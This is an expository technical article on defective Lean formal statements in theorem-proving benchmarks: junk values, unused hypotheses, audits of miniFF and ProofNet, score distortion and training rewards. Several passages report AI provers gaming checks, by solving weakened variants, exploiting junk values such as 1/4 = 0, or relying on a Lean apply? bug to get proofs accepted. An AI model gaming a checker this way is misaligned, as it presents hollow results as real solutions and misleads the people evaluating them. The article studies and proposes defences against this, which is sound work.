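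Reading the accepted proofs often shows that the prover solved a related question instead of the intended one. AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. In one of the others, the answer depended on the meaning of "density": the agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the lower-density version remains open. In another, it resolved only a variant of the problem.

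Cases that rest on junk values are harder to document. The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof of Erdős problem 480 by exploiting a formalization error, but such an error need not involve a junk value. None of the accounts of open problems described here attributes a solution to a junk value. The clearest case comes from the miniF2F benchmark, where DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved a problem about the fourth root of 11 in which 1 / 4 is 0.

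When a problem asks for an answer, the solver can also exploit junk values by choosing an answer that triggers them. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, where the solver replaces the placeholder `sorry` with a value. Lean accepts the rational number 1, but it also accepts the natural number 0, because that answer makes Lean divide in ℕ, where `1 / 2` is 0. The repository now declares the answer separately with a fixed type, such as ℚ. If a benchmark doesn't do this, someone has to read the submitted answer as well as the proof.

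A proof that is long or took a lot of compute can also depend on a junk value. A prover may need hundreds of lines for the ordinary cases of a problem and then prove the one difficult case using x / 0 = 0. Ranking proofs shortest first would put such a proof near the bottom of the reading list.

### Hypotheses that the proof never uses

The first thing to check in a suspicious proof is which hypotheses it needed. Lean's standard linter warns about named hypotheses that a proof doesn't use, and in `fermat_two` it would list both `hp` and `h2`. The linter can miss unneeded hypotheses, because tactics such as `simp_all` may include them in the proof term anyway. Deleting a hypothesis and recompiling the proof is more reliable. The review tool by Che and colleagues already does this.

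The unused-variable checker from Ammanamanchi and colleagues examines only the statement, so it can't determine whether a proof of `fermat_two` needed p to be prime.

Proofs often leave a guard such as 0 < n unused, and this is usually harmless. An unused hypothesis that makes the problem difficult may mean the formal statement is wrong, and a calculation on paper can settle whether it is. Without the hypothesis that p is prime, `fermat_two` would state that every natural number p ≠ 2 divides 1 − 2ᵖ⁻¹. This is false in ordinary arithmetic for p = 4, but Lean accepts a proof of it, so the formal statement must differ from the informal one.

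If no such counterexample exists, the hypothesis may simply be redundant, as in problem 124. The check also doesn't apply to statements without hypotheses, such as the claim that some positive x satisfies (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 0.

### Searching the proof for junk values

The checks that evaluators already run on submitted proofs don't help here. Comparator, the checker in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, accepts a proof if four conditions hold:

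- it proves exactly the published statement;
- it leaves every definition behind that statement unchanged;
- it uses only Lean's three standard axioms;
- the kernel accepts it when Comparator replays it from the beginning.

These conditions stop a prover from cheating, for example by adding an axiom. But `fermat_two` satisfies all four, because it is a valid proof of the statement as published.

A more specific search would look in the proof term for lemmas that state junk values. None of the audits described here ran one, so the argument for it rests on reasoning rather than measured results. Mathlib and Lean's core library have named lemmas for most of the conventions:

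| Operation | Lemmas that state or imply its junk values |
|---|---|
| Division | `div_zero`, `inv_zero`, `Nat.div_zero` |
| Natural subtraction | `Nat.sub_eq_zero_of_le`, `tsub_eq_zero_of_le` |
| Square root | `Real.sqrt_eq_zero_of_nonpos` |
| Logarithm | `Real.log_zero`, `Real.log_neg_eq_log` |
| Supremum of real numbers | `Real.sSup_empty`, `Real.sSup_of_not_bddAbove` |
| Derivative | `deriv_zero_of_not_differentiableAt` |
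| Integral | `MeasureTheory.integral_undef` |
| Infinite series | `tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable` |

The search would find `Nat.sub_eq_zero_of_le` in `fermat_two`. The reader then has to check where the expression it simplifies came from, because junk values that appear only inside a proof are harmless, as the first section explained. In `fermat_two`, the lemma is applied to 1 − 2ᵖ⁻¹, which is part of the theorem's conclusion. If the lemma had simplified an auxiliary expression that the prover introduced, it would not have affected the theorem's meaning.

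The search should cover the submitted proof and any lemmas the prover added, but not the proofs inside Mathlib. Mathlib's general theory of fields includes the convention 0⁻¹ = 0, so a search through everything a proof depends on would flag many sound proofs about division.

This restriction lets some uses of junk values through. A proof can reduce 0 / 0 to 0 with `zero_div`, the lemma that 0 divided by anything is 0. The lemma's name doesn't indicate a junk value, because the lemma is an ordinary fact when the divisor is nonzero. The name of `div_eq_zero_iff`, the lemma from the earlier disproof, doesn't indicate one either, although the lemma relies on a junk value when the denominator is zero.

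Proofs by computation need no lemma at all. Lean's proof of the earlier equation 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0 is the single word `rfl`, which tells Lean to evaluate both sides. In the discussion that Srinivas began, Kyle Miller wrote that authors who use natural subtraction have to prove separately that they are not "in the truncation regime". For concrete numbers, that takes one more computation:

```lean
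example : 12^3 < (10^3 + 9^3) := by decide
```

This proves that the subtraction did truncate. Another option is to evaluate the same expression over the integers and compare the results.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that `decide` can make a task trivial when the goal has the wrong type or is too concrete. They recommend that evaluators specify which tactics are allowed and keep the exact proof. If an evaluator saves only whether Lean accepted each submission, nobody can later check the proofs for junk values.

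### Leaving the junk value unspecified

A theorem depends on a junk value if changing that value would make the theorem fail. In Voss's 2023 discussion of hidden junk values, Winston Yin proposed testing Mathlib for this dependence. Contributors would mark every function that has a junk value, and someone would occasionally change those values and see whether the library still compiled. Moritz Doll replied that it would not, because Mathlib sometimes uses the values to state theorems with fewer hypotheses. Buzzard had once considered something similar and concluded that the extra complication was hard to justify.

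The test makes more sense for a single benchmark statement, which no other theorem depends on. For such a test, a variable works better than the hidden value that Voss had proposed. The author replaces the suspicious operation with an unknown function that agrees with the ordinary one wherever the guard holds:

```lean
theorem fermat_two' (sub : ℕ → ℕ → ℕ)
    (hsub : ∀ a b, b ≤ a → sub a b = a - b)
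    (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h2 : p ≠ 2) :
    p ∣ sub 1 (2 ^ (p - 1))
```

The subtraction in the exponent can stay because p is at least 2, so it never truncates. The new theorem has to hold for every choice of junk value, but it fails if `sub a b` is 1 whenever a < b, because p = 3 then gives `sub 1 4` = 1, which 3 does not divide. The truth of the original statement therefore depended on the junk value being 0.

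This version of the test is also a proposal without a published tool. Its result should come from proving or disproving the new theorem, as here. It shows little if the old proof stops compiling, because Mathlib's lemmas about ordinary subtraction don't apply to `sub`. Only the operations in the statement should change, so that the prover can still use junk values in intermediate steps.

This test keeps the exceptional inputs and changes only the values there, whereas the earlier comparison of guarded and unguarded versions removes those inputs. This is useful for `fermat_two`, where the guard 2ᵖ⁻¹ ≤ 1 would contradict the other hypotheses and make the theorem vacuous.

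A theorem that fails the test may still be sound. The rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c depends on the value of division by zero. If x / 0 were 1 for every x, then c = 0 would give 1 = 1 + 1. Junyan Xu noted that some useful theorems about natural subtraction likewise hold only because the junk value is 0. Joseph Myers observed that several of Mathlib's real functions, including the square root and the logarithm, return the real part of the corresponding complex function at inputs outside their ordinary domain. Their junk values are consistent with one another, so many lemmas need fewer hypotheses, and changing one value alone would break those lemmas.

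A reader therefore still has to decide whether the exceptional case belongs to the informal problem, though this is sometimes quick. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (2026) concerns the conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A number is powerful if the square of each of its prime factors also divides it. The definition in formal-conjectures counts 0 and 1 as powerful because Lean assigns both an empty set of prime factors. This can't affect the conjecture, since any triple that starts at 0 or 1 contains 2, which is not powerful.

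The test can also pass a faulty statement, because an unspecified real number is still a real number. An existence claim can exploit Gabriel Ebner's earlier example from Voss's discussion, (a / b)² + 1 > 0:

```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 = 0 ∧ (1 / x) ^ 2 + 1 > 0 :=
  ⟨0, by norm_num, by positivity⟩
```

The first condition forces x to be 0, where 1/x is undefined, so no such x exists in ordinary mathematics. In Lean, x = 0 satisfies the conditions whatever value 1/0 is given, so only a requirement that the denominator be nonzero would expose the error.

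## What statement errors do to prover scores, and what repairs change

No prover can solve a false statement, so false statements lower benchmark scores. Weakened statements, which include vacuous ones and those that a junk value makes provable, raise scores because they are easier than the informal problems behind them. Most of the benchmarks in the 2026 audit contain both kinds of error, so their effects on scores partly cancel.

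Let u be the share of unprovable items and w the share of weakened ones. Let p be a prover's pass rate on sound items and q its pass rate on weakened items. Then

measured rate = (1 − u − w) · p + w · q.

Suppose u and w are both 0.1, p is 0.6 and q is 0.9. The sound items contribute 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48 and the weakened ones 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09, for a total of 0.57. This is close to p, although a fifth of the items are defective.

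The measured rate differs from p by w · (q − p) − u · p. Both terms depend on the prover, so the same defects distort different provers' scores by different amounts. In the table, u and w are both 0.1 throughout.

| p | q | Measured rate | Share of accepted proofs that belong to weakened items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 56% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 16% |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 11% |

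A weak prover gets most of its credit from the weakened items, and its score nearly doubles. A strong prover loses more from the false items, because it would have solved most of them in their correct form. Its score cannot exceed 1 − u, which is 0.9 here.

The errors can also reverse a ranking. A prover with p = 0.62 and q = 0.70 scores 0.566, while one with p = 0.60 and q = 0.95 scores 0.575. The second prover ranks higher even though it is worse at the sound problems.

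*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports figures that fit the first row of the table. Its 4-billion-parameter prover, given the correct answers, solved 46.0% of the statements from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The study flagged 9.6% of those solved statements as unfaithful. The prover solved only 9.3% of the harder problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 87.5% of those solved statements were unfaithful. The AIME has just 30 problems a year, so the 87.5% figure is rough.

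### Estimating the true pass rate

A maintainer can estimate p without repairing the whole benchmark by auditing separate samples of the solved and unsolved items. In the example with a score of 0.57, the prover solves 57 of every 100 items, and 9 of these are weakened. Of the 43 unsolved items, 10 are unprovable and 1 is weakened. That leaves 48 sound items solved and 32 unsolved, so p is 48/80, or 0.6.

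Experts have to check the unsolved sample to separate false statements from hard ones. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), expert formalizers tried to prove up to two unsolved statements from each part of the benchmark that they audited. They could use all of Mathlib, search tools and AI assistance, which the tested models could not. Many of the statements were provable, so counting every unsolved item as defective would overestimate u.

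### Twenty repaired problems

To measure the effect of false statements directly, Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems from four datasets, all with certified defects that made them unprovable, and corrected the statements by hand. They then ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original statements. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the corrected ones, and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2.

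The zeros on the original statements were inevitable, so only the results after correction are informative. With just 20 problems, those results are imprecise. Three successes are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Both provers are also small models from 2025. A stronger prover would probably solve more of the corrected problems, so the errors in the originals would have lowered its score more.

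The experiment can't show how much a whole benchmark's score would change, because the researchers chose the problems because they were defective. Measuring that would require repairing a complete benchmark and rerunning the same provers on it.

### miniF2F before and after correction

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 miniF2F problems by hand and corrected more than 300 Lean statements. Sixteen had been unprovable because of errors such as missing brackets or a wrong Mathlib function. Many others were easier than the original problems. In an example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, a 1981 Olympiad problem defines a function f by recursion and asks for the value of f(4, 1981). The Lean version only requires a proof of the recurrence f(4, y + 1) = 2^(f(4, y) + 3) − 3.

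The corrected benchmark, miniF2F-v2, has two versions. In v2s, the formal and informal statements match, and both may include the answer. In v2c, the Olympiad and multiple-choice problems have their original contest wording, so the prover sometimes has to find the answer too. Because this makes v2c harder, v2s is the better measure of what the repairs changed. The table gives results on the 244 test problems, with 32 attempts per problem.

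| Prover | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

All five provers scored 5 to 10 points lower on v2s, so the original benchmark had overstated their performance. Their ranking stayed the same. The paper's text also mentions an 11.2% drop for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on v2c, which is the relative change on the validation problems, where its score fell by 8.9 points, from 79.4% to 70.5%.

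Ospanov and colleagues also report results for three groups of defective problems. The table below shows the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The row for the other problems comes from subtraction and assumes that the groups don't overlap.

| Test problems | Number | Solved in the original | Solved in v2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable in the original | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
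| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| Others | 146 | 106 | 105 |
| Total | 244 | 179 | 166 |

This prover gained 5 problems from the repairs and lost 17, and the net loss of 12 accounts for nearly all of the drop. Goedel-Prover-V2 lost 19 problems overall, but only a net 2 in the three groups. The other 17 losses must come from corrections outside the groups or from chance differences between runs, so the fall in its score does not reflect weakened statements alone.

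Comparing the measured rate with p assumes that defective items, once repaired, are as hard as the sound ones. But DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 72% of the other problems in v2s, 66% of the repaired simplified ones, and only 38% of those that had been unprovable. Authors may make more mistakes on complicated problems, which are also harder to prove. If so, p is higher than the score that a fully repaired benchmark would give.

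In a further test, a language model translated the informal problems into Lean and a prover then worked on the translations. With the Kimina autoformalizer and Goedel-Prover-V2, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems, but the share fell to 49.2% when human graders gave no credit for excessively simplified problems. On the repaired version, v2s, Lean accepted proofs for slightly fewer problems (74.2%), but the share credited with solving the intended problem rose to 69.7%.

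The corrected benchmark may still contain errors. The static checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues produced eight certified findings in each version of miniF2F-v2, including three counterexamples, but Ospanov and colleagues report formal proofs of every problem. A statement can't have both a proof and a counterexample, so either the two groups examined different files or one of the results is wrong. Compiling the published proofs against the audited files would settle the question.

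### Three audits of ProofNet

How many errors an audit finds depends heavily on its method. The same static checkers certified only five defects in the original ProofNet. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, compared the formal and informal statements by hand and found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (31.8%). Their corrected version is ProofNet#. *Ground False*, a paper at ICML 2026, counts 204 unfaithful statements among 367 (56%), including 104 that are false.

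*Ground False* used a partly automated pipeline to produce its own corrected version, ProofNet-Verified. Lean checks whether each statement is provable, a language model judges whether it is faithful, and people review the results. The last two steps are needed because disproofs cannot expose the 100 statements that are unfaithful but not false. On six other benchmarks, the pipeline found between 4.8% and 60.0% of the statements unfaithful. The paper attributes this spread mainly to how curators built the benchmarks.

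Because 104 of those 367 statements are false, no prover can legitimately score above about 72% on the set. For a prover with p = 0.6, the formula gives 51% if the other 100 unfaithful statements are all weakened and q = 0.9, and 43% if those 100 are as hard as the sound ones.

Not every unfaithful statement changes the score. In one ProofNet exercise, T is a linear map from a finite-dimensional space V to a space W, and the task is to show that V has a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at 0 and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional. The theorem is true without this condition, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it essential. In Mathlib, as in ordinary mathematics with the axiom of choice, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and U can be a complement of the null space. The Lean statement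 is therefore slightly more general than the original, and still provable. Whether an audit counts the omission as an error can depend on how strict the audit is.

The headline counts in *Ground False* don't separate junk values from other causes. The linter issued only 32 arithmetic warnings on the original ProofNet, so even if each marked a different defective statement, the operations it covers would explain roughly 32 of about 200 errors at most. The total for all junk values could be higher, because textbook analysis exercises may well use operations the linter doesn't cover, such as suprema and integrals.

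Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the provers they tested had lower pass rates on ProofNet once its weakened statements were corrected as in ProofNet#, but they do not say how much lower. Their checkers still found one counterexample in ProofNet#.

Faulty statements also distort tests of translation. Some metrics compare a model's translation with the benchmark's Lean statement and give credit if Lean can prove them equivalent. If the benchmark's statement is wrong, a correct translation is marked wrong and a translation with the same mistake is marked correct. *Ground False* finds that these two effects make the differences between models look smaller. In a forum discussion in November 2024, Auguste Poiroux gave the same reason for correcting ProofNet, but conceded that it might be too late for the prover results already published.

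### Keeping a correction from decaying

A correction helps only if readers can tell which scores used it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used variants of miniF2F alone, and papers often don't specify which one they tested. A newer variant isn't always better. The version from the company Harmonic restores the missing half of a 1983 Olympiad problem, the part that asks when equality holds. But it reduces another problem, about an operation defined by a∗b = aᵇ + bᵃ, to the bare calculation 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

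Maintainers should therefore publish each set of corrections under a new version number, with a list of the changed statements, and keep the old version available. Lean's public leaderboard, lean-eval, does something similar with new problems, which reviewers examine before adding them in later releases. Saved proofs can reduce the work of rescoring. If one still compiles against the corrected statement, the prover keeps its credit. Otherwise, the prover has to try again, because it might find another proof.

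The release should also pin the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, since a statement depends on definitions that may change. The original ProofNet had to spell out what a perfect set is, because Mathlib had no definition when the benchmark appeared. ProofNet# uses Mathlib's later predicate `Perfect`. The two definitions are mathematically equivalent, but a prover that needs to switch between them must first prove the equivalence.

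The package registry Reservoir can help users find compatible versions. Its *ProofNet-lean4* page lists one commit of a ProofNet port that builds on Lean 4.18 and 4.19, and another that builds on 4.16 and 4.17. A successful build shows only that the statements still pass the type checker.

Keeping a benchmark on one Lean version also preserves that version's bugs. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug in the tactic `apply?` could make Lean report success without sending the theorem to the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, including one in miniF2F. Maintainers of a benchmark that uses an old version need to either run a separate kernel check on every submitted proof or upgrade Lean and review the statements again.

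That review needs more than a comparison of the text. Che and colleagues tested their review tool on 229 pairs of consecutive revisions of Mathlib files, with one simulated review decision for each theorem. Of 12,898 decisions, 118 needed another look because the theorem's internal form, or a definition it used, had changed. In 78 of the 118, the text of the statement was identical. One commit changed how Lean interpreted a definition without changing the definition's text, which affected 26 theorems that used it. A proof that still compiles doesn't show that the theorem's meaning is unchanged, because the kernel checks the proof against the new meaning.

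These were small changes to single files, so the low rate of 0.9% is weak evidence of what would happen in an upgrade that spans a year. When the Lean or Mathlib version changes, the tool sends every decision back for review. Benchmark maintainers can start by rerunning the linter, the searches for disproofs and the saved proofs, and then read the statements whose results changed.

One setting stops Lean from turning undeclared names into new variables, the error behind the arbitrary z in the ProverBench problem about 4kxy − 1. Here the author meant to write `k ∣ n` but typed `m`:

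```lean
set_option autoImplicit false

theorem divisor_le (k n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) (h : m ∣ n) : k ≤ n := by
  sorry
```

With the first line, Lean rejects the theorem because `m` is undeclared. Without that line, `m` becomes an unrelated number and the theorem is false, for example when m = n = 1 and k = 5.

The placeholder `sorry` is also risky in a released file. Lean adds the unproved theorem to the file's known facts, so a later proof could cite it and, if the theorem is false, derive anything. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which checks the types in a statement without making it available to other proofs. A checker that rejects proofs with nonstandard axioms would also catch any proof that relies on `sorry`.

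Even careful authors should expect to publish corrections. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people wrote and reviewed by hand. Three further rounds of review with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found formalization mistakes for 11 of the 50 papers. For another 7, the theorem was false as stated in the source paper because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. The authors fixed these problems before release and have found no others since. The dataset paper also reports 511 merged fixes in the formal-conjectures repository by October 2, 2026.

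### Defective problems in training data

A defective item counts once in a benchmark score, but training can reward it many times. Suppose a reinforcement learning system makes 32 attempts at each problem in every round, and a weakened problem stays in the set for ten rounds. If 90% of the attempts succeed, the model receives 288 rewards for proofs that avoid the intended problem. Those rewards reinforce whatever made the proofs work, such as choosing an input where a denominator is 0 or looking for contradictory hypotheses. The score experiments above don't measure how far such habits carry over to sound problems.

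Attempts to prove a false statement normally waste computing time and earn no reward. An attempt can earn a reward only by exploiting a bug in the checker, so training on false statements can reinforce only these exploits.

Removing every problem that the prover never solves gets rid of the false statements, along with some sound ones that are hard. The weakened statements stay, because the prover does solve them. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) estimated in an audit that only about 43% of the statements proved in Lean were faithful to their problems. In one case, a problem whose answer is 129 had become the claim that some n satisfies n > 125 and n = 129. The estimate is rough because it rests on 45 examples and one annotator, but it shows that acceptance by Lean can be a poor training signal when nobody checks the translations.

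Developers who find a defective item should repair or remove it before the next round. They also need to delete its accepted proofs from the training data, except those that still compile against the repaired statement. If the system also trains on the unfinished goals of failed proofs, as Goedel-Prover-V2 does, the defect may have spread to problems with different names.
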